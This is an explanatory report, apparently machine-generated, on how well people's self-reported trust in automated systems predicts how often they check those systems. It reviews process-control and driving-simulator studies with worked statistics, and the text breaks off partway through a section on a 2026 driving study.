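# How well checking frequency tracks self-reported trust in automation

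## What is being compared when trust ratings are set against checking?

Automation is the use of machines for work that people used to do, such as holding an aircraft on course, steering a car, diagnosing a fault in a chemical plant or drafting an answer to a question. These systems are imperfect, so the people who use them have to decide how closely to watch them. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, ask people how much they trust a system, usually on a numbered scale, and record how often they check it. One would expect people who trust a system more to check it less.

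An operator in a chemical plant's control room might rate the statement "I can trust the system" 6 out of 7 after a shift in which she opened the raw sensor data behind every alarm from a fault-diagnosis system. Her rating evidently did not predict that she would accept the alarms without checking. It may have predicted that she would act on them once she had checked, that she would check less than a colleague who would have given a 3 (he opens the data twice per alarm), or that she would check less than she did in the week after the system missed a leak. These are different predictions, and one rating paired with one count of checks cannot test any of them.

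### Trust, dependence and checking

The most widely used definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Other writers had defined trust as an intention or a behaviour. Lee and See organised these definitions using a scheme from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this scheme, so it comes two steps before what a person does with the machine.

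The choice of definition affects any comparison with checking. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition of trust between people, which is also widely used, describes a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party". A questionnaire based on this definition comes close to asking people whether they are content not to check, so a correlation with checking would follow partly from the wording. The problem arises in practice because many questionnaires mix items about attitude with items about intention, according to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*.

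Dependence means using a system or acting on its advice. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, divides it into compliance, which is agreeing with an alert, and reliance, which is agreeing with the system when it signals nothing wrong. (Lee and See use "reliance" for dependence in general.) Checking is any act by which a user tests the system's actions or output. The operator in the control room checks every alarm. If she also acts on every alarm, her checking and her dependence are both at their maximum. A colleague who has switched the system off does neither. The literature does not always distinguish checking from dependence, and Patton notes that researchers sometimes use eye tracking to measure dependence.

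Complacency is checking an automated system less than the situation calls for. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded from a review of experiments that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. However, a low count of checks doesn't establish complacency without a standard for how much checking would have been enough, and people who miss an occasional failure may still be monitoring sensibly. Lee and See cite one such standard, proposed by the psychologist Neville Moray, in which operators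 balance the effort of monitoring against the probability of a failure.

### Why more trust should mean less checking

Moray's balance also gives the plainest reason to expect an inverse link. Let *p* be the operator's own estimate of the probability that an alarm is wrong, *L* the loss she avoids by catching the error, and *c* the cost of a look at the raw data. Checking pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

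More trust means a smaller *p*, so a look is worth the time on fewer occasions. But *L* and *c* matter just as much. Suppose she thinks one alarm in 50 is wrong, an undetected error loses 500 minutes of production (*L*), and a look takes 2 minutes (*c*). Each look saves an expected 10 minutes and takes only 2, so she should look every time. She would have reason to stop only if her estimate fell below one wrong alarm in 250, and she could rate her trust 6 out of 7 with either estimate.

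Few people make such calculations at a control panel, and Lee and See give feeling a large part in trust, but they still expect less checking when trust is higher. In their account, trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. People may also monitor a highly trusted system less, so their trust may keep growing even if faults occur occasionally. Checking can also lower trust, since an operator who finds an error has a reason to lower her next rating. A negative correlation alone does not show which of these processes produced it.

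Reported trust and checking frequency are unlikely to correlate perfectly. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet lack the time to engage it. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) make the same point about drivers in *Trust in automated vehicles*. Checking also has causes other than distrust, including workload, risk, and the time and effort a check takes. The findings are accordingly mixed. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites some studies in which reported trust and behaviour were closely related and others in which they diverged.

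### How people report their trust

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, surveyed the methods in use and found that researchers most often write their own scale, frequently a single question about how much the person trusts the system. People can answer a single question repeatedly without losing track of the task. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people do 40 trials of a picture-recognition task with an imperfect decision aid, a system that gives a recommendation and leaves the choice to the person. After every trial, participants marked a line running from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", and the researchers converted the mark to a number from 0 to 100. Correct advice raised the next rating by between 1 and 2 points on average, and wrong advice lowered it by about 4 or 5. A rating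 therefore reflects trust at the time it is given, and a count of checks from the first half of a session may correspond to a different level of trust than the one a person reports at the end.

Longer questionnaires cover several aspects of trust. In 1996, after experiments with a simulated process plant, Muir and Moray published items on which people rate how predictable the system is, how far they can count on it, how much faith they have that it will cope with future conditions, and how much they trust it overall.

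The best-known questionnaire is the twelve-item scale of Jian, Bisantz and Drury, published in a journal in 2000. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes how the researchers developed it from words instead of theory. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged which of 138 words had to do with trust. Another 120 people rated how closely the words on a revised list related to trust or distrust, and a third group compared 30 of the words pair by pair for similarity. The researchers then used cluster analysis to sort the words into groups and wrote a statement for each of twelve groups. Five statements express distrust ("The system is deceptive") and seven express trust ("The system is reliable"). People rate each from 1, not at all, to 7, extremely. To get one score, researchers reverse the five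 distrust items and average all twelve.

The scale has known weaknesses. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), a review page at George Mason University, notes that the developers tested words and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, examined whether the scale biases people's answers, and Kohn and colleagues report that it biases them towards the positive end. This bias would not affect a correlation with checking if it raised everyone's rating by the same amount, but it would if it compressed the ratings near the top of the scale.

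The more serious gap for this report is that Jian and colleagues left it to later experiments to test whether people who rate a degrading system lower also rely on it less. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) examined a related question, how trust scores relate to people's intention to use an AI system. In two studies of 270 people each, statistical models that included the trust score explained more than 70% of the variation in that intention. But the participants had only read a short description of the system, and the trust score and the intention came from the same survey, so this was a much easier test than predicting how often somebody opens a file of sensor readings.

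Trust scores also depend on the scale used. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the group with the most reliable aid averaged 81.6 on the last single rating, 72.1 on the Muir and Moray items and 64.9 on the Jian scale, all within about half an hour.

Questionnaires differ, too, in which trust they are after. Hoff and Bashir distinguished three layers in a 2015 review that is also called *Trust in automation*, and Walker and colleagues give plain definitions of them:

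- Dispositional trust is a person's stable tendency to trust automation in general, before meeting any particular system.
- Situational trust belongs to one moment and its circumstances, such as an overtaking manoeuvre in heavy rain.
- Learned trust grows out of experience with one system.

A rating of "machines" in general, taken before a session starts, is a remote predictor of what someone will do at the tenth alarm. It can even point the wrong way. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people with a high score for complacency potential, a general attitude to automation, detected 53.4% of the failures of a system with constant reliability. Low scorers detected 18.7%. (Detecting failures is a result of checking and not a count of it, so the comparison is indirect.)

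### How researchers record checking

Glances are the most common physiological evidence of trust. An eye tracker or camera records where a person looks, and the researcher counts the looks at an area of interest or adds up their duration. Monitoring frequency is the number of checks per unit of time. Kohn and colleagues recommend eye tracking because it works in real time and hardly disturbs the task, but they warn that a glance bears on trust only when trust is at issue. A driver may look at the road to read a sign rather than to check the automation. Eye trackers also miss checks made with other senses. Lee and See quote a boiler operator from Shoshana Zuboff's fieldwork who used to know how the boiler was running from its sounds, and whose coworkers went by smell.

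Display sampling is a narrower category that includes only looks at the displays showing what the automation, or the process it controls, is doing. In a simulator, the researcher can hide each display until the operator calls it up, so each look is deliberate and time-stamped. However, the operator may need the same display for her own work. If she is adjusting a valve by hand, for example, looking at the flow meter is not a check on the automatic pump.

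With decision aids, researchers can log raw-data access, which means recording when a person opens the information the aid used to form its advice. This is probably the clearest sign that the person intended to verify the advice. A study can report the share of recommendations for which a person opened the data, or the share of the relevant readings they opened. Neither measure shows whether the person understood what they saw. Both also depend on how much time or effort it takes to open the data, which some experimenters set on purpose. Kohn and colleagues mention one study that imposed a 30-second penalty for each verification.

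Output checking means testing a finished product before acting on it, for instance by running a piece of code or looking up a reference. Logs miss much of this checking because it happens in another browser window, on paper, or in the head of someone who already knows the answer. Many surveys therefore use self-reported checking, asking people how often they verify. Self-reports cover every kind of check, but they rely on memory and can be distorted by people's wish to look careful. They also put the trust rating and the checking measure on the same form, so a habit of choosing high or low numbers can create or hide a correlation.

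### Reading a correlation

Most of the studies summarise the link with Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*. For *n* people with trust ratings *x* and checking rates *y*,

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² · Σ(*y* − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The coefficient runs from −1 to +1. A negative value means that people with above-average trust tend to check less than average, which is the expected pattern, and a value of 0 means no straight-line relation. Signs need care, because some researchers score distrust, or time spent looking away from the system, and the same pattern then comes out positive.

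The square of the correlation *r* is the share of variance that the two measures have in common. With *r* = −0.40, *r*² is 0.16, so differences in trust ratings account for 16% of the variance in checking and leave 84% unaccounted for. At *r* = −0.70, the share is 49%.

A correlation from a small sample is also imprecise. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a transformation that gives an approximate margin of error. One computes *z* = artanh *r*, which is ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]. This quantity has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3), whatever the true correlation. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval for *z*, and the inverse function, tanh, turns its two ends back into correlations. For *r* = −0.40 and 30 people, *z* is −0.424 and the standard error is 0.192, so the interval for *z* runs from −0.801 to −0.046, and the interval for *r* from −0.66 to −0.05.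 The same correlation in samples of other sizes gives:

| People | Standard error of *z* | 95% interval for *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.333 | −0.79 to +0.23 |
| 30 | 0.192 | −0.66 to −0.05 |
| 100 | 0.102 | −0.55 to −0.22 |
| 300 | 0.058 | −0.49 to −0.30 |

With a dozen participants, a measured correlation of −0.40 between trust and checking is compatible with a true correlation that is very strongly negative or weakly positive. Two small studies that report −0.60 and −0.10 may differ only by chance.

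The formula assumes that the *n* observations are independent, so it matters whether the control room operator is compared with other people or with herself at other times. A between-person correlation shows whether people with higher trust ratings check less than others. A within-person correlation shows whether one person checks less when her own rating is higher. The two can have opposite signs. Suppose the operator opens the data for 8 alarms in 10 when her rating is 6, and for all 10 when a false alarm lowers it to 5. A more easy-going colleague opens 3 in 10 at a rating of 3, and 5 in 10 at a rating of 2. Each of them checks more when trust drops, so the within-person correlation is negative. But the operator has higher ratings than her colleague and also checks more, so the between-person correlation is positive.

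To estimate the within-person correlation, a researcher needs several ratings and several checking rates from each participant, and can then subtract each person's averages and correlate what remains. Pooling all participants' trials mixes the within-person and between-person correlations. It also overstates the precision, because 20 people with 40 trials each are not 800 independent observations. A study that takes one rating from each person at the end of a session can estimate only the between-person correlation, however many glances it records.

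## What did the early process-control experiments find?

*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996), one of the most cited studies of trust in machines, reports two experiments in which people operated a simulated milk pasteurisation plant with an unreliable pump. The operators used automation they trusted and switched to manual control when they distrusted it. Trust and monitoring were inversely related, as one would expect, though the correlation apparently comes from only six operators.

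### The plant and its faults

Jieun Lee rebuilt the simulation almost three decades later, and this description follows her version (Lee, 2020, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*). Raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump moves it to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at between 70 and 85 °C goes to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, while cooler milk returns to the main vat to be reheated. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible while keeping about 500 litres in the main vat. The plant shuts down if the main vat runs empty.

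The operator always sets the heater's steam by hand. She can run the pump manually, by typing in a target flow, or automatically, with a controller that matches the flow to the incoming milk. She can switch modes at any time, so the share of time the pump spends in automatic mode is a measure of her dependence on the automation.

The pump could deliver exactly the flow requested, 10% more, or a flow that varied randomly around the target. Its display could show the true flow, a figure 10% too high, or a randomly wrong one. Each participant ran all nine combinations of pump and display.

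These faults make it harder to interpret how often an operator checks. Suppose milk comes in at 20 litres a second and the operator sets the pump to the same rate. The flow display will read 22 if the pump delivers 22 and the display is accurate, or if the pump delivers 20 and the display adds 10%. She can't tell these cases apart from the flow display, however often she looks at it. She has to watch the main vat, which slowly drains in the first case and stays level in the second. An operator who distrusts the pump therefore has a reason to look at the flow display more, but one who distrusts the display has a reason to look at it less and at the vat more. Whether trust should correlate positively or negatively with checking depends on what the trust question asks about and which looks the researcher counts.

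### How the experimenters measured trust and monitoring

After every run, the operators answered questions by marking a 100-millimetre line that ended at "extremely high". One question asked how far they trusted the pump overall, and others asked separately about the pump's response and the accuracy of its display. Asking separately makes sense because Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function of a component lowered trust in another function of the same component, but did not spread to an independent component or to other systems. A rating of the pump should therefore be a much better match for how often operators look at the pump than a rating of the whole plant would be.

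Patton groups the experiments with studies that inferred monitoring from eye movements, so monitoring here means looking at the displays. But according to Lee, the original operators had the pump in automatic mode only 11.67% of the time. Unless the count included only looks made during those periods, many of the looks were probably for controlling the pump manually.

Operators who distrust the pump's controller take over by hand, and manual control requires looking at the display. This could produce an inverse correlation between trust and looking even if operators never check the automation. In Lee's replication, lower trust went with more manual pump adjustments (*r* = −0.48). She did not count looks, so her data cannot show how much extra looking those adjustments involved.

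### Six people or hundreds of runs?

Patton's review tabulates three correlations from Muir and Moray, each with six subjects. It averages the one for monitoring with results from later studies, including one of drivers' glances. If each correlation compares six people, Fisher's method gives these intervals:

| Trust correlated with | *r* | 95% interval for six people |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | −0.41 | −0.92 to +0.60 |
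| Use of the automation | +0.71 | −0.24 to +0.97 |
| Use of the automation | −0.16 | −0.86 to +0.75 |

The estimated correlation for monitoring is negative, but with only six people, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from almost perfectly negative to fairly strongly positive.

The two correlations for use look contradictory, and the review's table includes no explanation of how they differ. The +0.71 fits the "high positive correlation" in Muir and Moray's summary. But with six people, the two intervals overlap so much that chance alone could explain the difference.

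The −0.41 correlation was probably not calculated across six people, although Patton describes the correlations in her review as between participants. With six people, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Neither −0.41 nor +0.71 reaches that threshold, yet Muir and Moray presented the links with monitoring and use as findings.

Lee's replication also provides indirect evidence that the −0.41 more likely came from pooled runs. Lee followed the original statistical methods and reported a correlation between trust and use of +0.31 with 322 degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom are two fewer than the number of observations, so she had 324 observations from nine operators, with four runs per operator on each of nine versions of the plant. If Muir and Moray pooled runs in the same way and on the same schedule, their six operators supplied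 216 observations.

With 216 independent observations, the interval for −0.41 would be −0.52 to −0.29, which looks convincing. But 36 runs by one operator are not independent. A rough correction takes account of how much of the variance lies between operators. If this share is *a* for trust and *b* for monitoring, then *N* observations with *m* per operator are worth about

*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ab*]

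independent ones. Suppose half the variance in each measure lies between operators. The 216 runs are then worth about 22 independent observations, and the interval widens to −0.71 to +0.01. If all of the variance lay between operators, the 216 runs would be worth exactly six. The real shares are unknown, so the true margin of error could be anywhere between these extremes.

Lee's data show how far pooling can mislead. Her correlation of +0.31 has a *p* value below 0.001, but three of the nine operators always ran the pump by hand and another three always left it in automatic mode. Two-thirds of the observations therefore came from people whose use of the automation never varied, regardless of their trust. These six people can contribute only to a between-person correlation, and the two groups' trust ratings did not differ reliably (*p* > 0.4). A correlation of +0.31 over nine people would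 have a 95% confidence interval of −0.45 to +0.81.

A pooled correlation also doesn't show what caused the link. A pump that delivers 10% too much gives the operator a reason to lower her trust rating. It also drains the vat faster than she intended, so she needs to look more often to keep it at 500 litres. The fault could cause both changes even if her trust didn't affect where she looked. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to change trust without changing the plant's behaviour, for instance by telling some operators that the pump had a poor record.

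### What the replications tested

Muir proposed in 1994 that trust in a machine develops in the same way as trust between partners was thought to. In her account, people first judge whether the machine's behaviour is predictable, then whether they can depend on it, and finally whether they have faith that it will cope with situations they have not seen. She and Moray tested this by checking which of the three ratings best predicted overall trust at different stages of experience. They found the reverse order, with faith the best predictor at first, then dependability and finally predictability.

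Two later papers contradicted that order. The first grew out of Lee's thesis work. Twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba trained on the rebuilt plant for at least eight sessions each. Three later let the main vat run out of control and crashed the plant, which left nine for the analysis. Dependability was the best single predictor of overall trust at all four stages examined, from the first use of the automatic pump to the experimental session without faults. It accounted for 86% to 92% of the variance, compared with 26% to 69% for faith.

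Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because the dependability question asked how far the operator could "count on the pump to do its job", which is close to asking whether she trusts it. The predictors also correlated strongly with each other at some stages, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Still, *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from two further experiments, the second with engineering students like those in the original study. Dependability was again the best predictor at the start, and predictability and faith became important later, so the original claim that trust begins with faith now looks weak.

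The replications neither support nor weaken the inverse relation between trust and monitoring. FORRT's page on *Trust in automation. Part II*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists the 2021 publication by Lee and colleagues as a "failed" replication, but that label does not cover monitoring, which Lee did not measure. She recorded the plant's score, the number of manual pump adjustments and the time in automatic mode. The results that Long and colleagues summarise concern what predicts trust, so they do not test the relation either.

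The replications suggest that the monitoring test would be hard to repeat. Lee's operators had the pump in automatic mode 63.9% of the time, more than five times the original figure, so checking the flow display would have meant something different for them. Their average overall trust also varied little across the nine versions of the plant, from 72.8 to 84.9 out of 100, and some participants could not identify the errors. Of the two kinds of fault, only display faults had a statistically significant effect on overall trust, which averaged 83.0 with the accurate display and 74.9 with the randomly wrong one. Muir and Moray had found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that did not affect the plant's performance.

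If trust barely changes between conditions, monitoring has little to correlate with. A new experiment would probably need faults larger than 10% and more operators. If the true between-person correlation is −0.41, an experiment needs about 45 people for a better than 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level.

### How often should an operator look?

Even a well-established inverse correlation would not show that trusting operators check too little. Neville Moray, Muir's co-author, and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a low sampling rate is evidence of complacency only when it falls below an optimal rate, which the researcher has to work out separately. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of the term in safety investigations, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor system design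 may be at fault.

The optimal checking rate depends first on how quickly a display changes. A standard result in signal theory is that one can reconstruct a fluctuating signal from samples taken at slightly more than twice the frequency of its fastest component. Suppose the level in the milk vat takes at least 100 seconds to rise and fall, while the steam temperature can do so in 10. The operator then needs to check the vat about 1.2 times a minute and the temperature about 12 times a minute.

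Now suppose she looks at the vat twice a minute and the temperature six times. Compared with the optimal rates, she checks the vat more than she needs to and the temperature only half as often as she should. If she is complacent about either, it is the temperature, but someone using only the raw counts might infer that she trusts the temperature control less because she checks it three times as often.

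An operator can also miss faults without being complacent. The temperature might exceed its limit for only two seconds at the top of a slow rise. An operator who looks every five seconds, the optimal rate in this example, would catch that with a probability of 2/5. To catch every such event, she would have to look at least every two seconds, which would leave less time for the vat and the pump.

The signal-theory rule leaves out the cost of looking and the cost of missing something. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, built a model that assigns costs to the way people divide their attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated. They applied it to data from earlier experiments. People with constantly and highly reliable automation monitored at a higher cost than the model's optimum,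 which could suggest complacency, but their monitoring became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson judged this improvement inconsistent with complacency as the explanation for poor monitoring overall. One would expect people to become more complacent as they got used to a reliable system.

Whether an operator is under-sampling depends on the model's costs. In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the best sampling strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. Under the simpler rule that an operator should look when *p* × *L* exceeds *c*, a more reliable system has a smaller *p* and may need fewer looks. An operator who gives a reliable pump a high trust rating and seldom looks at it could therefore be under-sampling by the first standard but behaving sensibly by the second.

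## Do drivers who report more trust look at the road less?

In a driving simulator, the car can do all the steering and braking while the driver works on something else. A driver who glances up from a touchscreen is therefore more likely to be checking the automation than an operator who looked at the displays in the pasteurisation plant, where those who distrusted the pump ran it by hand and needed the displays to do so.

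Drivers who report more trust tend to look at the road less in these experiments. But in a much-cited 2016 experiment by Sebastian Hergeth and colleagues, the correlations were only about −0.26, and with 35 drivers they could be due to chance. Other experiments found clearer differences in gaze after changing how well the car drove or the information it gave the driver, but those changes also gave drivers reasons unrelated to trust to look more or less.

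### Counting looks at the road

Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) used a typical set-up in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*. Thirty drivers sat in front of three screens showing a two-lane highway, and the simulated car kept its lane and speed. On a touchscreen to their right, the drivers repeatedly had to find and touch a single Q in a field of Os. Hergeth and colleagues used the same kind of task. Searching for a Q while watching the road is hard, so every look up takes some time away from the task.

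An eye tracker recorded where the drivers looked. Petersen and colleagues counted any fixation of at least 120 milliseconds as a glance, and a glance at one of the three screens as a look at the road. They calculated two measures and benchmarked them against Hergeth's. The monitoring ratio is the proportion of time a driver spends looking at the road. Monitoring frequency is how often the driver's gaze switches between the road and everything else, so looking up and back down counts as two switches.

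If a driver looks at the road *f* times per second for an average of *d* seconds, then

monitoring ratio = *f* × *d*.

A driver who looks up for half a second every 4 seconds watches the road 1/8 of the time. So does a driver who looks up for 2 seconds every 16 seconds, but that driver leaves the road unwatched for 14 seconds at a time. A study that reports only the share of time spent watching the road, or only how often drivers look up, can miss a difference in the other measure.

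Glances at the road also mean different things depending on whether the driver is allowed to look away. In a Level 2 car, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout, so a conscientious driver who trusts the car completely may look at the road as much as one who doesn't trust it at all. In a Level 3 car, the driver can usually turn to something else but has to take over when alerted. Looking at the road is then largely optional, and distrust is a plausible reason for doing it.

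### Thirty-five drivers and a weak correlation

Hergeth's 35 drivers could look away. They did the search task during highly automated driving, and the researchers compared their gaze with their dispositional, situational and learned trust. They reported a "consistent relationship": people with higher trust tended to monitor the automation less frequently. Patton tabulates two of the correlations, and Fisher's method gives their margins of error:

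| Trust rating correlated with monitoring | *r* | 95% interval for 35 people |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional trust | −0.25 | −0.54 to +0.09 |
| Situational trust | −0.27 | −0.55 to +0.07 |

Both correlations are negative, as expected, but each trust rating accounts for only 6% or 7% of the variance in monitoring, and both intervals include zero. With 35 people, a correlation has to exceed 0.33 in size to be significant at the 5% level. Even in a one-sided test for a negative correlation, it would have to exceed 0.28.

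The second correlation does not confirm the first the way a new experiment would, because both use the same drivers and the same glances. People who trust machines in general probably also tend to trust the car they are in. If the study happened to recruit a few trusting people who rarely look up, they would have pushed both correlations in the same direction.

The intervals are also compatible with a fairly strong link, since either true correlation could be −0.5. The experiment was too small to settle the matter. If the true correlation is −0.27, a study needs about 105 drivers, three times as many as Hergeth had, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

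Situational trust, which concerns the drive in progress, and a general attitude to machines have correlations with glances that differ by only 0.02. That difference is too small in a sample of this size to show which predicts glances better, though one might have expected situational trust to be the much stronger predictor. Patton's table has no entry for learned trust, which is arguably the most relevant of the three because it comes from the driver's experience with this particular car.

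Hergeth and colleagues also found that monitoring frequency fell as trust rose over the session. This is probably better evidence than the two correlations, because some people look around more than others whatever they think of the car, and following drivers over time removes much of that difference. However, drivers also get used to the simulator and better at finding the Q as a session goes on, which could raise their trust ratings and reduce their glances even if neither affected the other.

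### Cars that drive well and cars that drive badly

Walker, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, reported a strong relationship between trust and gaze. Drivers with higher trust ratings looked at the road less, paid more attention to a secondary task, and had lower electrodermal activity. Electrodermal activity is how well the skin conducts electricity, which rises with even slight sweating, and researchers use it as a sign of stress or arousal.

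The experiment's design may be one reason the link is so much clearer than in Hergeth's. *Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation* (Wang, 2018), a master's thesis by one of the co-authors, appears to describe the same experiment. The simulated car drove perfectly for one group of participants and poorly for the other, and participants rated their trust after every driving phase. The group with the perfect car gave higher ratings, and trust was negatively associated with gaze.

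This design makes ratings vary a lot, which helps if one wants to detect a correlation. It can also create one. Suppose two equal groups differ by *D*₁ standard deviations in trust and by *D*₂ in monitoring, in opposite directions, and that trust and monitoring are unrelated within each group. The correlation for everybody together is then

*r* = −*D*₁*D*₂ / √[(4 + *D*₁²)(4 + *D*₂²)].

If both differences are two standard deviations, *r* is −0.50. This would be true even if, among drivers in the same car, trust ratings were unrelated to how often they looked up.

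Such a correlation could still reflect trust, but the car's behaviour could also have changed ratings and looking separately, as with the faulty pump. A swerve makes drivers look at the road however they would rate the car. Correlations within each group would help to separate these explanations, because everyone in a group has the same car.

Walker and colleagues also found that gaze and electrodermal activity together predicted trust ratings better than either did alone. How much the second measure can add depends on how much it overlaps with the first. For example, if gaze correlates −0.5 with trust and electrodermal activity correlates −0.3, gaze alone accounts for 25% of the variance in trust. Together, the two measures account for 34% if they are uncorrelated with each other, but still 25% if they correlate at +0.6 because nervous drivers both sweat and look up.

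Adding a second predictor to an ordinary regression also never worsens its fit to the same data, so a small improvement could be due to chance. The evidence for electrodermal activity seems weaker than that for gaze. In the thesis, Wang concluded only that gaze appeared to be a reliable indicator of trust, despite having expected both measures to be related to it. Fitting the combined measure on one set of drivers and using it to predict another set's trust ratings would test it in practice.

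### Did gaze and trust come apart?

In Petersen and colleagues' experiment, drivers' gaze largely followed their trust ratings, which is consistent with the other two experiments. The "disconnect" that Petersen and colleagues reported between trust and behaviour was in how drivers took over from the car.

Every driver did three sessions of about ten minutes. Stopped vehicles appeared on the road four times in each session, two or three times in the driver's own lane. The car could not steer around them, so the driver had to take over. In one session the car gave no messages. In another it announced "Stopped vehicle ahead", and in a third it followed this warning with "Take control now" or "No action needed". After each session the drivers rated their trust on items adapted from Muir and Moray. The averages were:

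| Measure | No message | Warning | Warning and instruction | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 | 0.02 |
| Time looking at the road | 18.0% | 12.0% | 12.5% | 0.025 |
| Gaze switches per second | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Time before taking control | 9.1 s | 8.0 s | 9.9 s | 0.04 |
| Distance from stopped car before lane change | 97 m | 130 m | 85 m | 0.048 |

With either kind of message, drivers reported more trust and spent less time looking at the road than with no message. The two kinds of message did not differ reliably on either measure. The monitoring ratio therefore changed as one would expect from the trust ratings.

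Drivers who received an instruction, however, took over later and closer to the stopped car than drivers who received only a warning, although their trust ratings were about the same. Petersen and colleagues had expected trusting drivers to wait longer, but a simpler explanation is that the drivers were probably waiting for the instruction. It came about 9 seconds after the stopped car appeared, and drivers took control after an average of 9.9 seconds. Taking over also reflects how much drivers depend on the automation, not how often they check, so this result has little bearing on whether trusting drivers check less.

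The result for monitoring frequency is less clear. Gaze switches fell by 18% with the warning, from 0.44 to 0.36 per second, but the differences between conditions were not significant. This is weak evidence that frequency stayed the same, because the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 50% to a rise of about 13%. That interval treats the two averages as independent, which is only roughly right because the same drivers produced both.

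Time spent looking at the road fell by a third and switches fell by 18%, so by the formula for the monitoring ratio, the average look must also have become about 18% shorter, from roughly 0.8 seconds to 0.7. Drivers seem to have looked up a little less often and a little more briefly, and only the combined change was large enough to detect reliably with 30 people. A study that only counted checks would have reported no effect.

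A bigger problem with reading these results as an effect of trust is that the messages could have raised trust and reduced looking separately. No other traffic was moving on this highway, so stopped vehicles were the main thing a driver had to look out for, and the car announced every one of them in the two message conditions. A driver who heard the announcements had less reason to look up, even if her trust in the car's driving hadn't changed.

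The points system gave drivers good reason to look at the road when there were no messages. They earned one point for each completed search and lost 15 for coming within 76 metres of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, or 25 for a collision or an emergency stop. They completed about 145 searches in a session, or about one every 4 seconds. In the 0.8 seconds a look took, they could have earned about a fifth of a point, but missing one vehicle could lose them the points from a minute or more of searching.

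Drivers were not necessarily complacent when they looked at the road less after the messages. A stopped vehicle was visible for about 14 seconds before the car would reach it, and for more than 11 seconds before the car came within 76 metres. Without messages, drivers looked up about every 4 or 5 seconds. That is more often than they needed to just to notice the vehicle, though they also had to work out which lane it was in and leave time to steer.

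Petersen and colleagues don't report a correlation between individual drivers' trust ratings and their gaze. The three average ratings correlate with the three average monitoring ratios at about −0.97, but this is almost no evidence of a link, because there are only three points and one change in the car's messages could have moved both measures.

The number of searches a driver completed is indirect evidence about attention. When the car gave no message or only a warning, trust made little difference to that number. When the car added an instruction to the warning, drivers with higher trust completed more searches. Perhaps trust frees a driver's attention only when the car also gives an instruction, though performance on the search task also depends on how fast a driver's eyes and fingers move.

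The search task, whose difficulty the experimenter sets, also affects where drivers look. Patton describes a 2017 study by Zhang and Yang in which people spent less time looking at an automated task as their workload rose, while their trust stayed the same. In a 2018 study by Karpinsky and colleagues, people under a higher workload looked less at the automated task and also trusted it less, although people who trust automation less usually look at it more. A driver may therefore rarely look up from a hard search task because they are busy, not because they trust the automation.

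### When drivers have to watch the road

Letting the car drive changes where people look, apart from any effect of trust. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, cite a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers directed 75.4% of their gaze at the road when driving manually and 41.2% when the car drove. Both figures are far above the 12% to 18% in Petersen's experiment, where drivers earned points for looking elsewhere. One can therefore learn very little about which drivers trusted the car more by comparing glance rates across experiments.

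Cai and colleagues tested 34 drivers without a secondary task. The drivers sat in a Peugeot 308 with its powertrain removed, facing a 180-degree screen. The simulated car was at Level 3, but the drivers had to stay attentive and respond to takeover requests. The researchers expected drivers with more trust to look less at the speedometer and central mirror, and more at a tablet mounted in the car. They also expected these shifts to be larger at high levels of trust. A linear correlation could understate such a relationship.

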